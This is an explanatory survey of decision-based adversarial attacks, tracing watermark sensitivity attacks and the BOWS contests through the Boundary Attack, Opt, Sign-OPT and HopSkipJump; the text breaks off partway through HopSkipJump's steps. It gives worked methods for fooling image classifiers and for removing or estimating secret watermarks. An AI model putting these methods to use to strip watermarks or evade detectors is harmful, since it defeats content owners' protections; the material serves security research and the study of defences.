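# Hard-label adversarial attacks: how the starting point and the stopping rule affect the size of the perturbation

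## Attacks that see only the classifier's decision

A hard-label adversarial attack, also called a decision-based attack, changes an input, usually an image, so that a classifier decides differently about it. A classifier is any program that sorts inputs into classes, such as a spam filter. The attacker sees only the classifier's decisions. They begin with an input that already gets the wrong decision, often one that looks nothing like the original, and move it towards the original step by step. The difference that remains at the end, called the perturbation, therefore depends on where the attacker began, how they searched and when they stopped.

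An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model misclassifies it. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of a network that correctly classifies an image as a tiger cat, but classifies it as a bus after slight changes to the pixel values. People often cannot see the difference. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the idea to 1988 and to 2004 work on fooling spam filters. In 2013, two groups independently showed how to find adversarial examples for neural networks systematically, and the field then grew quickly.

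### Three levels of access

With full (white-box) access, the attacker has the model's structure and weights and can compute its gradient, which shows which way to change each pixel and how much the change matters. With access to scores, the attacker submits an image and gets back a number for each class, say 0.91 for "cat" and 0.04 for "bus". With access to decisions alone, the attacker gets back only the label "cat". *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) sorts attacks by these levels. Some services fall in between, and *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks, adds a level at which the attacker gets scores for only the top few classes. A transfer attack needs no answers from the target. The attacker builds adversarial examples on their own surrogate model and hopes that these also fool the target.

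Decision access is the hardest of the three because a small change to the image usually leaves the decision the same. Suppose darkening one pixel slightly lowers the score for "cat" from 0.910 to 0.908. An attacker who sees scores learns that the change helps, but one who sees only the decision gets "cat" both before and after. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, describe what the attacker faces as a step function, flat on either side of a sudden jump. Standard methods follow a slope, so they don't work on the flat parts. Small changes alter the decision only at the jump, which is the decision boundary, so most of these attacks go there first.

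Each input the attacker submits is a query, and queries are the main cost. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, attacked one image classifier at three levels of access, with the same limit on the perturbation each time:

| What the attacker received | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for the classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
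| Top class and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top class only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The last row is based on 100 images and the others on 1,000. Its result also reflects the particular algorithm as much as the level of access. Ilyas and colleagues replaced the missing score with the share of randomly perturbed copies that kept the wanted label, and each such estimate takes many queries. At the $2.40 per thousand queries they quote for one commercial classifier, a median attack of this kind would have cost about $6,500.

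Later attacks need far fewer queries. NIST says recent black-box techniques typically need under 1,000, while *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that decision-based attacks still take up to tens of thousands, most of them nearly identical. Both can be right, because the count depends heavily on how small a perturbation the attacker requires.

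Researchers study the hardest case mostly because it is the one outsiders face. Brendel and colleagues argue that deployed systems rarely expose scores, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, add that operators withhold them on purpose, because of privacy rules and the limits of mobile hardware. A face-recognition service, for example, may return only "match" or "mismatch". *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) calls decision access the most limited black-box setting "and hence the most practical". That inference holds for access, since anyone who can use a service gets its decisions, but not for queries, which an operator can count, charge for and cut off. Most evaluations therefore fix a query budget, the largest number of queries the attacker may make for one input.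 Chen and colleagues allowed 25,000 per image in 2019, while Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, report results at 500 to 5,000.

### The problem in symbols

Write $x^\star$ for the original input and $x'$ for an altered one. Let $\phi(x')$ be an indicator that equals 1 when the classifier's decision on $x'$ is the one the attacker wants, and −1 otherwise. In the form that Chen and colleagues use, the attacker's problem is

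$$\min_{x'} \; d(x', x^\star) \quad \text{such that} \quad \phi(x') = 1,$$

where $d$ measures distance. The attacker can work out $d$ for free, since they hold both images. Each look at $\phi$ costs a query.

What counts as the wanted decision depends on the goal. In an untargeted attack any class other than the original one will do. In a targeted attack the attacker names a class $t$ in advance and only $t$ counts. If $F_c(x')$ is the classifier's hidden score for class $c$, and $c^\star$ is its original decision, then $\phi$ is the sign of a margin $S$:

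$$S(x') = \max_{c \neq c^\star} F_c(x') - F_{c^\star}(x') \quad \text{(untargeted)},$$

$$S(x') = F_t(x') - \max_{c \neq t} F_c(x') \quad \text{(targeted)}.$$

The decision boundary is the set of points where $S$ equals zero. An attacker who sees only the classifier's decision learns whether $S$ is above zero, but can't track gradual increases in $S$ as an attacker with scores can.

Targeted attacks are harder, and the difficulty grows with the number of classes. Yuan and colleagues tested this by using a random image from outside the target class to set a direction, meaning which pixel values to raise and which to lower. They then changed all the values by the same growing amount and checked whether the classifier output the target class at any point. It did for 21% of directions on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in 10 classes, 3.6% with 100 classes, and 0.5% on ImageNet, which has 1,000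 classes. The classifiers also differed, so the number of classes may not explain all of the drop. Because an attacker can't count on reaching the target class this way, a targeted attack normally starts from an image already in that class.

In a second version of the problem, Yuan and colleagues fix a perturbation limit $\epsilon$ and a budget $Q$, and ask whether the attacker can find any successful input within both. This gives success rates instead of the perturbation sizes that the first version gives. It is hard to convert between the two, because an attacker who only has to get under $\epsilon$ can stop there without finding out how much smaller the perturbation could have become.

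### How big is a perturbation?

Two measures dominate. For the ℓ2 size, take the difference in every pixel value, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. The ℓ∞ size is simply the largest single difference. (A colour pixel has three values, for red, green and blue.)

Papers usually put pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas image files commonly store whole numbers from 0 to 255. An ℓ∞ size of 0.02 corresponds to 0.02 × 255 = 5.1, so no value in the stored image changes by more than 5 grey levels out of 255. Chen and colleagues round such figures up, which would give 6. An ℓ2 size means very little without the dimensions of the image. Dividing it by the square root of the number of pixel values and multiplying by 255 gives a kind of average change per value. An ℓ2 size of 10 corresponds to about 6.6 grey levels on a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, and to 46 on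 one of 32 × 32.

Neither ℓ2 nor ℓ∞ size tracks visibility exactly. Brightening every value in the 224 × 224 image by 0.02 gives an ℓ2 size of about 7.8, and a viewer would be unlikely to notice. Turning 20 neighbouring black pixels white instead gives the same ℓ2 size to within a fraction of a percent, but leaves a visible speck. The ℓ∞ measure separates these two cases (0.02 against 1), but one stray pixel in a busy texture also scores 1, the maximum, and hardly anyone would spot it. Both measures also ignore where the change falls, so noise in a clear sky counts the same as noise in foliage. Some attackers don't use these measures at all. *Back in Black* (Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues, 2021) describes one attack that recolours the image and another that replaces an area of it with a patch. A smaller ℓ2 or ℓ∞ size is decent evidence of a less visible change when the image and the type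 of change are the same, but weak evidence otherwise.

### From a starting point to the boundary

Most hard-label attacks follow a pattern that Liu and colleagues divide into two stages. The attack first finds a starting point and moves it to the boundary, then refines it.

The starting point does not have to be close to the original image. Brendel and colleagues assume only that the attacker knows one perturbation that works, "however large". For untargeted attacks, Chen and colleagues blend random noise into the original image and increase the proportion of noise until the decision changes. For targeted attacks, they start from any image that the classifier already puts in the target class.

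Next comes a binary search along the straight line between the two images. Let position 0 be the original and position 1 the starting point, so that the image at position $\alpha$ is the mixture $(1-\alpha)x^\star + \alpha\tilde{x}$, where $\tilde{x}$ is the starting point. Suppose the decision changes at 0.37, which the attacker doesn't know. They query the midpoint, keep the half that must contain the change, and go again:

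| Query | Position | Wanted decision? | The change lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | yes | 0 and 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | no | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | yes | 0.25 and 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | no | 0.3125 and 0.375 |
| 5 | 0.3438 | no | 0.3438 and 0.375 |
| 6 | 0.3594 | no | 0.3594 and 0.375 |
| 7 | 0.3672 | no | 0.3672 and 0.375 |

The attacker keeps 0.375, the upper end of the interval, because that image got the wanted decision. If the starting point was at an ℓ2 distance of 40 from the original, the perturbation is now 15. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the line's length. Chen and colleagues set a much finer tolerance for ℓ2, which requires 26 queries on a 224 × 224 image.

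A line can cross the boundary more than once, and binary search may not find the crossing nearest the original. If there had been another interval of wanted decisions between 0.10 and 0.15, none of the seven queries would have landed in it. To guard against this, Cheng and colleagues start their attack by stepping outwards from the original in small equal steps until the decision changes, then use binary search. This takes more queries and can still miss an interval narrower than one step.

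Binary search alone leaves a large perturbation because it shortens the perturbation without changing its direction. According to Brendel and colleagues, a plain search along a random direction gives perturbations orders of magnitude larger than those of other attacks. For example, suppose that in two dimensions the original is at (0, 0), the boundary is the vertical line x = 3, and the attack starts at (6, 8), a distance of 10 from the original. Binary search ends at (3, 4), a distance of 5. The nearest point on the boundary is (3, 0), a distance of 3, and the attacker has to move along the boundary to reach it.

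The attacker looks for a nearby point that still gets the wanted decision and is closer to the original, or from which a new binary search will end closer. Queries near the boundary are useful because the classifier's decision varies there. HopSkipJump combines many of these decisions to estimate the gradient's direction. *Sign-OPT* (2019) compares directions instead, using one query at distance $\lambda$ from the original along a new direction to find whether the boundary in that direction is nearer or farther than $\lambda$. After each move, the attacker usually searches back to the boundary and repeats the process until the query budget runs out, the perturbation is small enough or progress stops. The order of these steps varies between attacks, and some skip the binary search.

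In the drawing, the starting point matters a good deal in the short run, since the first binary search from (6, 2) ends at a distance of 3.2 instead of 5. It makes no difference in the long run, because the boundary is straight and every attacker who continues long enough reaches (3, 0). Real classifiers have curved boundaries, so an attacker who accepts only improvements can get stuck at a boundary point that is closer than those around it but not the closest overall.

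### Watermark detectors as classifiers

A watermark detector decides whether an image, video, sound or text contains a hidden signal. If it answers only yes or no, it is a classifier with two classes, and everything above applies to it. *Fraternal Twins* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2017) gives the same formula for both problems: find the smallest change $t$ for which $f(x+t)$ is the wanted answer, which for a watermark is "not detected". With two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same. Many detectors decode a string of bits and compare the share that match with a threshold, but the attacker sees only which side of the threshold the image fell on. A starting point is easy to find, since heavy enough damage destroys any watermark along with the picture. The harder task is to restore the picture while keeping the watermark undetected. A classifier that calls a cat a bus is wrong,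 but a detector that finds no watermark in the altered image may be right, because the attacker has ruined the signal. The search is the same in both cases, and Quiring and colleagues found that researchers in watermarking and in machine learning had developed much the same attacks in parallel without noticing each other's work.

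## 1998 to 2008: yes-or-no attacks on watermark detectors

Watermarking researchers were attacking detectors using only yes-or-no answers about two decades before anyone attacked neural networks this way. Ingemar Cox and Jean-Paul Linnartz published such an attack on watermark detectors in 1997, and Brendel and colleagues published theirs on neural networks in 2017. Film and music companies wanted a watermark detector in every player and recorder, so that the device would refuse to play or copy a pirated disc. Anyone who bought a recorder would then own a detector, and could test as many altered copies as they liked without opening the case. In *Watermark estimation through detector analysis*, Kalker, Linnartz and van Dijk (1998) asked whether an attacker could deduce the detector's secret from its answers, and how much work this would take.

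### Correlation detectors

The simplest detectors of the period work by correlation. The owner keeps a secret pattern $w$, with one small positive or negative number for each pixel, and adds it to the image too faintly for anyone to notice. To check an image $x$, the detector multiplies each pixel by the matching number in the pattern and adds up the results:

$$c(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i.$$

The detector answers yes if the sum reaches a threshold. In an unmarked image, the positive and negative products mostly cancel because the image is unrelated to the pattern. Marking the image adds $w_i^2$ to the sum at every pixel, and these terms accumulate because they are all positive.

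For example, an image might have six pixels with the values (52, 50, 47, 49, 51, 55), and the secret pattern might be (+1, −1, −1, +1, +1, −1). Their correlation is 0, although real images rarely give exactly 0. The owner adds three times the pattern, which gives (55, 47, 44, 52, 54, 52) and a correlation of 18. If the threshold is 10, the correlation exceeds it by 8 and the detector finds the watermark.

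### The sensitivity attack

The attacker has the marked image and the detector, but knows neither the pattern nor the threshold. They learn nothing by changing one pixel of the marked image by one grey level, because the correlation only moves from 18 to 17 or 19 and the answer stays yes.

So the attacker first damages the image until it is close to the threshold, replacing one pixel after another with a mid-grey of 50. The detector still returns yes after the first replacement (the correlation is now 13) and the second (10), but no after the third (4). The attacker restores the third pixel to 44, then tries 45 and gets another no. They keep the last image that got a yes, (50, 50, 44, 52, 54, 52), which is exactly at the threshold.

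From there a change of one level is enough to flip the answer. The attacker raises each pixel by 1 on its own, and puts it back before trying the next:

| Pixel raised by 1 | Correlation (hidden from the attacker) | Answer | Inferred sign in the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | yes | + |
| 2 | 9 | no | − |
| 3 | 9 | no | − |
| 4 | 11 | yes | + |
| 5 | 11 | yes | + |
| 6 | 9 | no | − |

The last column is the secret pattern. The attacker subtracts it from the undamaged marked image. Subtracting it once lowers the correlation to 12, and subtracting it again lowers the correlation to 6, at which point the detector outputs no. The result is (53, 49, 46, 50, 52, 54), which is within one grey level of the original, an image the attacker never saw.

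The attacker would have found the same pattern with a different damaged image, because the boundary of a correlation detector is flat. The direction that leads most steeply across it is $w$ everywhere, so one good estimate of that direction is enough. Where the boundary curves, the estimate depends on where the attacker makes it.

### What the attack costs

The toy attack took 12 queries, six of them for the six pixels. In *Analysis of the Sensitivity Attack against Electronic Watermarks in Images*, Linnartz and van Dijk (1998) explain that the number of queries grows with the size of the image because each query reveals at most one bit of information about the watermark. A random pattern of $n$ plus and minus signs holds $n$ bits, so learning all of it takes at least $n$ queries. For a 512 × 512 image, that is 262,144 queries.

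Attacks can come close to this minimum in the number of measurements. El Choubassi and Moulin's *New sensitivity analysis attack* (2005) describes an attack that needs at most $n+1$ operations for a signal of $n$ values. Each measurement can take several queries, though, because an image rarely sits exactly at the threshold and the attacker has to search for it. Their later *Joint Detection-Estimation Games for Sensitivity Analysis Attacks* gives the total number of queries as $K \times L$, where $L$ is the number of test signals and $K$ is the number of search steps for each.

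An attacker who stops measuring early knows only a fraction $f$ of the signs. In a flat-boundary scheme like the toy one, they can still get below the threshold by subtracting the known part of the pattern more strongly, but this multiplies the ℓ2 size of the perturbation by $1/\sqrt{f}$. Stopping after a quarter of the measurements therefore doubles the size of the perturbation.

### The blind Newton sensitivity attack

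Many detectors are more complicated than a correlation, and their boundaries aren't flat. Comesaña, Pérez-Freire and Pérez-González (2006), in *The blind Newton sensitivity attack*, designed an attack that uses only the detector's yes-or-no output and assumes no knowledge of the detection function. They proposed it for removing watermarks and also for forging them. Two of the three, at the University of Vigo in Spain, give the steps in *Breaking the BOWS Watermarking System* (Comesaña and Pérez-González, 2007):

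1. Draw a random direction, which amounts to faint noise over the whole image.
2. Strengthen the noise until the watermark disappears, then use binary search to find the strength at which it just disappears. Record the squared length of this perturbation.
3. Change one component of the direction by 0.001, find the boundary again and record the new squared length. The difference, divided by 0.001, is the slope for that component. Do this for every component.
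4. Move the direction against the slopes, which should shorten the perturbation. If it gets longer instead, cut the step by 30% and try again.
5. Stop if the image is good enough. Otherwise go back to step 2 with the new direction.

In symbols, let $h(s)$ be the point where the direction $s$ meets the boundary, measured from the marked image. The attack minimises $\|h(s)\|^2$ with the update

$$s_{k+1} = s_k - \xi_k B^{-1} \hat{\nabla}_k,$$

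where $\hat{\nabla}_k$ holds the estimated slopes and $\xi_k$ is the step length. Newton's method would use the matrix $B$ to account for curvature. That was too much computation for a whole image, so Comesaña and Pérez-González set $B$ to the identity matrix, and what they actually ran was ordinary gradient descent.

Because the attack assumes so little, it has to search for the boundary at every component. With the tolerance used, each search takes more than 20 queries on a 512 × 512 pixel image, so a single pass over all the pixels needs more than five million queries.

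### The first BOWS contest

The Break Our Watermarking System contest (BOWS) tested such attacks on a working scheme. ECRYPT, a European network of cryptology researchers, opened it on 15 December 2005. The organisers kept the scheme secret for three months, then published it and left the contest open, without a prize, until 15 June 2006.

*Lessons from the BOWS Contest* (Westfeld, 2006) describes the contest's rules. Contestants received three watermarked greyscale images of 512 × 512 pixels, showing a strawberry, a woodland path and a church. They uploaded altered versions to a website, which reported whether the watermark was still there and how good the image quality was. To be ranked, a contestant had to remove the watermark from all three images and keep the quality of each above 30 dB.

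The decibel figure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is another way of writing the ℓ2 size. If $r$ is the root-mean-square change per pixel in grey levels, then

$$\text{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10} (255 / r).$$

At 30 dB the typical change is about 8 grey levels, and every further 20 dB makes it ten times smaller. PSNR has the same flaws as ℓ2 as a measure of visible change. When Westfeld shifted the woodland path image one pixel to the right, which hardly anyone would notice, the PSNR fell to 19.84 dB.

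At first, the website accepted 40 queries a day from each internet address. The organisers raised the limit to 5,000 in January and lowered it to 3,000 by the end of March. The watermark turned out to be embedded in 49,152 frequency coefficients, 12 for each block of 8 × 8 pixels. One query for each coefficient would have taken more than three years at the first limit but about ten days at 5,000 a day.

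The scheme withstood crude damage well. Westfeld darkened the strawberry image until only three shades of near-black remained, and the detector still found the watermark. Random noise removed it only when image quality fell to 17 to 20 dB, far below the minimum allowed. Nobody entered the ranking for the first six weeks.

A team from Binghamton University won the secret phase by exploiting this toughness. In *Reverse-Engineering a Watermark Detector Using an Oracle*, Craver, Atakli and Yu (2007) describe submitting images so badly damaged that no ordinary watermark should have survived. When the detector still found the watermark, they could infer from the type of damage which parts of the image it ignored. They then worked out which frequencies carried the watermark. They estimate that a person reasoning this way needs dozens of queries, while a general algorithm needs hundreds or thousands.

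They then damaged the largest coefficients until the watermark disappeared, and restored them one at a time, keeping each repair only if the watermark stayed undetectable. Amplifying coefficients gave better image quality than erasing them. In one image, multiplying four coefficients by 3.55 was enough. Their images averaged 39.22 dB and had a few obvious blocky marks.

Westfeld, working alone in Dresden, began his sensitivity attack on 24 March, after the secret phase had ended. In an initial trial, which went badly, he had brought an image near the threshold, then raised and lowered each of 4,096 coefficients by 20. For 308 of them, both changes removed the watermark, which can't happen with a flat boundary. He attributed this to the scheme's decoder, which searches for the most likely hidden message and so produces an irregular boundary.

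He changed the starting point. By trial and error he found that large changes to only three coefficients removed the watermark from the strawberry at 42.56 dB, which was better than the winning team's version of that image. From there he tested one more coefficient at a time. Before each query he calculated on his own computer how far he could reduce the existing changes if he also changed the new coefficient, so that every image he submitted would be an improvement if the watermark was gone. After about 2,500 queries he had 30 useful coefficients, and combining them gave 49 dB. After about 100,000 queries per image he had between 185 and 424, and no pixel had changed by more than 4 grey levels.

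The Vigo team did not compete, because one of its members sat on the contest's steering committee. They searched for the secret key by trying keys one after another in publicly available code, and after nine days found one that decoded the same message, "BOWS*", from all three images. With the key they could run the detector on their own computers as many times as they wanted, and they used it to test the blind Newton attack as if they knew nothing about the scheme.

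| Attack | PSNR, three images | Typical change per pixel, grey levels | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise (Westfeld) | 17 to 20 dB | 26 to 35 | a short search along one direction |
| Sensitivity attack with a model of visibility (John Earl) | about 38, 35 and 36 dB | 3 to 5 | slightly over 1,500 |
| Amplified coefficients (Craver and colleagues) | 39.22 dB on average | 2.8 | total not reported |
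| Sensitivity attack from a few coefficients (Westfeld) | 60.74, 57.05 and 57.29 dB | 0.2 to 0.4 | about 100,000 per image |
| Blind Newton, one pass (Comesaña and Pérez-González) | 56.34, 56.96 and 58.16 dB | 0.3 to 0.4 | unlimited; over 5 million per image by the estimate above |

Judging the scheme by the winning entry in March would have overestimated the smallest perturbation that removes the watermark by a factor of almost nine. Part of the later improvement may come from the published algorithm, although Westfeld thought he could have reached the same quality without it. Time and queries probably mattered more. More queries also helped the blind Newton attack. With slopes for only 4,096 of the 262,144 pixels, it already produced images above 40 dB, but a full pass gained at most another 16 to 18 dB, compared with the 18 dB that the square-root rule for flat boundaries predicts.

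The tiny perturbations were also fragile. A reviewer copied the Vigo team's attacked images out of the PDF of their paper, and the detector found the watermark again. The team repeated this and got the same result for two of the three images. They attribute it to smoothing during copying, which weakened the attack's fine noise more than the watermark. After a standard noise filter, the detector found the watermark in all three. An attack that stops just past the detector's boundary achieves an excellent PSNR, but even mild processing can push the image back across.

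### Broken Arrows

ECRYPT ran a second contest, BOWS-2, from 17 July 2007 to 17 April 2008, according to the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Break Our Watermarking System 2nd Ed*. Teddy Furon and Patrick Bas designed a new watermark for it, called Broken Arrows. Furon had been on one of the attacking teams in the first contest.

Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, explain how detection works. The detector applies a public wavelet transform, which separates an image into detail at different scales, and correlates the resulting coefficients with a set of secret patterns. This gives a short list of numbers, $r$. The owner also holds several secret directions in the space of such lists. For each direction $k$, a vector of length 1, the detector computes the cosine of the angle between $r$ and $k$,

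$$\cos\theta = \frac{|r^\top k|}{\|r\|},$$

and answers yes if the angle is small enough for any of them. The images that get a yes therefore form a set of cones instead of everything on one side of a flat surface. Multiplying all the coefficients by the same number leaves the angle unchanged, so a simple change of contrast doesn't remove the watermark. To mark an image, the owner picks the nearest cone and pushes the image as far inside as the allowed distortion permits. The contest set the cones' width so that about one unmarked image in a million would trigger the detector by accident.

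An attacker who can query the detector freely can still measure the slope of a cone-shaped detection region, because its surface is smooth. Furon and Bas therefore made the detector's answers partly random near the boundary and cut notches into the region.

In 1998, Linnartz and van Dijk had already proposed a way to reduce the leaked information by orders of magnitude, and Westfeld cites them for randomising the detector's decision boundary. In *Randomized Detection for Spread-Spectrum Watermarking* (Venkatesan and Jakubowski, 2005), the detector uses secret coin flips to choose parts of the image, runs a correlation test on each part and takes the median.

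Suppose the detector in the six-pixel example is randomized, so that the chance of a yes rises steadily from 0 at a correlation of 5 to 1 at a correlation of 15. Raising one pixel by 1 now moves that chance from 50% to either 40% or 60%, and the attacker needs about 65 queries per pixel, instead of one, to tell which with 95% confidence. If the same image always gets the same answer, the attacker also has to vary the copies slightly. But changing the pixel by 5 levels instead of 1 moves the correlation to 5 or 15, where the answer is certain again. A wider random zone protects better but also makes the detector less reliable for its owner.

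This trade can favour the watermark's owner. El Choubassi and Moulin calculated its effect for a related defence, in which the designer deliberately gives the detector a slightly wrong statistical model of images. In their example, the owner needs a signal about 6% longer to keep the same bound on errors, while the attacker needs almost eight times as many measurements for the same precision. The calculation assumes that the attacker estimates the watermark one component at a time, with random measurement noise.

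Notches in the detection cone can mislead the attacker's binary search. If the search ends in a notch, it finds the notch's wall, and the slopes there are a poor guide to the direction out of the cone. The drawback is that a marked image that falls into a notch goes undetected.

At first the organisers of BOWS-2 allowed only 30 queries a day from each address, so contestants had little chance to probe these protections. In the second episode they lifted the limit to allow sensitivity attacks. Westfeld got around the protections, and describes how in *Fast Determination of Sensitivity in the Presence of Countermeasures in BOWS-2* (2009). Researchers who used Broken Arrows to trace leaked copies later added a countermeasure against a flaw he had disclosed. The scheme is still used as a benchmark, and Gesny and Giboulot found it harder to defeat with yes-or-no queries than two neural watermarks.

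Bas himself then joined Westfeld in attacking the scheme. *Two key estimation techniques for the broken arrows watermarking scheme* (Bas and Westfeld, 2009) targets the secret key instead of a single image. Comesaña and Pérez-González had pointed out after the first contest that an attacker who has the key can remove the watermark from every other image marked with it, with almost no extra work, and can also forge the watermark.

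## 2017 to 2019: from random steps to an estimated gradient

The sensitivity attacks on watermarks measured the boundary one pixel or one coefficient at a time. A neural network that classifies photographs typically takes 150,528 pixel values (224 × 224 pixels in three colours), so estimating a single direction this way would take at least that many queries. The boundary of a neural network also curves, so the estimate becomes less accurate as the attack moves. Between 2017 and 2019, machine-learning researchers developed attacks that use only a few hundred random directions at a time, or just one.

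### The Boundary Attack

Brendel and colleagues did without measurements of the slope altogether. Their Boundary Attack makes small random moves and keeps the ones that work:

1. Find a starting image. For an untargeted attack this is pure noise, with every pixel value drawn at random between 0 and 255. If the classifier happens to give the noise the original label, draw again. For a targeted attack, take any image that the classifier puts in the target class.
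2. Add faint random noise whose length is a fraction $\delta$ of the current distance to the original, then adjust the result so that this distance stays the same. This is a sideways move.
3. Move a small fraction $\epsilon$ of the distance towards the original.
4. Query the new image. If it gets the wanted decision, continue from there. If not, discard it and try another random move from the old position.

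The attack accepts a move only if the new image is still adversarial and closer to the original, so the perturbation never grows. Whenever the attacker stops, the current image is the best found so far.

The attack adjusts both step sizes as it runs. A smooth boundary looks flat over a short enough distance, so about half of all short sideways moves from a point on it stay on the wanted side. The attack queries the sideways moves too, to measure how many succeed. If far fewer than half succeed, the boundary must curve within the length of a step, and the attack reduces $\delta$. If half or more succeed, it increases $\delta$. It adjusts $\epsilon$ in the same way, using the success rate of the inward moves. Only very small inward moves succeed close to the original, and Brendel and colleagues consider the search converged once $\epsilon$ has shrunk to zero.

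Brendel and colleagues tested the Boundary Attack on ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, and two other ImageNet classifiers. On ResNet-50, its perturbations were about 15% longer than those of DeepFool, a white-box attack, and about a third shorter than those of Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's white-box attack. Cheng and colleagues dispute the second comparison because Brendel and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack with one fixed setting instead of tuning it for each image. When Cheng and colleagues tuned it, its perturbations on ResNet-50 had an average ℓ2 size of 1.94, compared with 3.77 for the Boundary Attack after about 261,000 queries.

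Over 20 images, the Boundary Attack needed an average of 1.2 million predictions per image to converge, while DeepFool needed 7 predictions and 37 gradient computations. At $2.40 per thousand queries, the commercial price that Ilyas and colleagues quoted, 1.2 million queries would cost almost $2,900. An attacker who only wants a change too small to notice can stop much earlier. One targeted attack started from a picture of a Dalmatian, and after about 10,000 queries the image was clearly a cat to a person, but the classifier still returned "Dalmatian".

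Brendel and colleagues argue that such attacks are also useful for testing defences. Defensive distillation, for example, trains a network so that its scores saturate near 0 and 1. The gradient then almost vanishes, so a simple gradient attack that had worked on the undefended networks failed completely. The Boundary Attack doesn't use the gradient, and distillation made its perturbations only about 8% longer on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and about 50% longer on CIFAR-10.

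Brendel and colleagues also ran the attack ten times on the same image. The runs ended in two clearly different perturbations of similar size, and they concluded that the choice of starting point made little difference. This evidence comes from a single image and from runs that continued until they converged, whereas an attacker limited to 1,000 queries stops long before convergence.

### Distance as a function of direction

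Cheng and colleagues turned the problem into one that standard optimisation methods can handle. The classifier's decision jumps from one value to another, but the distance to the boundary usually changes gradually as the direction changes. For a direction $\theta$, they define

$$g(\theta) = \min\left\{\lambda > 0 : \phi\!\left(x^\star + \lambda \frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\right) = 1\right\},$$

the distance from the original at which the wanted decision first appears. The attacker looks for the direction that makes $g$ smallest. In the earlier drawing, with the original at (0, 0) and the boundary at x = 3, the direction towards (3, 4) makes an angle of 53° with the horizontal and $g$ is 5. At 40° it is 3.9, and at 0° it reaches its minimum of 3.

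Their Opt attack estimates the slope of $g$ from a small random change $u$ to the direction:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{g(\theta + \beta u) - g(\theta)}{\beta}\, u, \qquad \beta = 0.005.$$

The attack averages 20 such estimates, moves $\theta$ in the opposite direction to the average, and repeats. It is very similar to the 2006 blind Newton attack on watermarks, which also minimised the distance to the boundary over directions and measured slopes by repeated binary search. Cheng and colleagues cite no watermarking research. The main difference is that their attack samples 20 random changes of direction instead of going through every pixel, which reduces the queries needed for one update from millions to hundreds.

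The Opt attack paper proves that the number of iterations needed to reach a point where $g$ is nearly level grows in proportion to the number of pixel values, if $g$ is smooth and the binary searches are accurate enough. In its tests on 100 ImageNet images, the Opt attack reached an average ℓ2 size of 4.71 after about 127,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack reached 5.98 after about 123,000. The Opt attack also worked on boosted decision trees, which have no gradient for a white-box attack to follow.

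Binary searches use most of those queries. The same group then noticed that the attacker only needs to know whether $g$ goes up or down, not by how much, and that a single query is enough to find out. In the drawing, suppose the current direction is at 53° and the boundary there is at distance 5. To test 50°, the attacker queries the point at distance 5 in that direction, which is at x = 3.2. This point is past the boundary, so the boundary in that direction must be nearer than 5 and the turn is an improvement. At 56°, the point at distance 5 is at x = 2.8, short of the boundary, so that turn is worse.

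The Sign-OPT attack makes this test for 200 random changes of direction and combines them:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q} \operatorname{sign}\big(g(\theta + \epsilon u_q) - g(\theta)\big)\, u_q, \qquad Q = 200.$$

*Sign-OPT* needs a full binary search only to remeasure the distance to the boundary after each move. It starts by measuring that distance in 100 random directions and choosing the direction with the shortest. *Sign-OPT* reports that changing $Q$ affected the attack's speed but not its final result. *ADBA* (2024) extends this idea by testing two directions at the same trial distance to rank them, without locating the boundary exactly in either.

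On 100 ImageNet images, with the same ResNet-50, *Sign-OPT* gives these average ℓ2 sizes for untargeted attacks:

| Attack | 4,000 queries | 30,000 queries | 160,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 209.63 | 17.40 | 4.62 |
| Boundary Attack with biased sampling | 16.69 | 13.27 | 12.88 |
| Opt | 83.85 | 16.77 | 4.27 |
| Sign-OPT | 23.19 | 2.99 | 1.21 |

The second row is a refinement by Thomas Brunner and colleagues that favours kinds of noise that tend to fool image classifiers. It has the smallest perturbations at 4,000 queries but by far the largest at 160,000, because it hardly improves in between. The ranking of attacks can therefore reverse when the query budget changes. Sign-OPT's last figure is below the 1.51 of the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack. An attacker with full access to the model can do anything that an attacker who sees only its decisions can, so the white-box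 attack must have failed to find the smallest perturbation.

*Sign-OPT* proves convergence, but the guarantee is weak at this scale. The bound on the remaining slope has a term that grows as $d/\sqrt{Q}$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values, and running the attack for longer doesn't reduce it. For a 224 × 224 colour image, $Q$ must be more than 22 billion to bring $d/\sqrt{Q}$ below 1. The evidence that $Q = 200$ is enough comes from the experiments.

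### HopSkipJump

Half of the Boundary Attack's sideways moves fail, and the attack discards them. Chen and colleagues saw that the failures are as informative as the successes. On average, a random move that produces the wanted decision points towards the wanted side of the boundary, and one that fails points away from it. Their attack, HopSkipJump, combines both kinds of move to estimate the direction of the gradient, which leads most steeply across the boundary.

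In the ℓ2 version, iteration $t$ goes as follows:

1. Run a binary search between the current successful image and the original. This gives an image $x_t$ just on the wanted side of the boundary.
2. Draw $B_t = 100\sqrt{t}$ random vectors $u_b$ of length 1, and query $x_t + \delta_t u_b$ for each. Every answer $\phi$ is +1 or −1.
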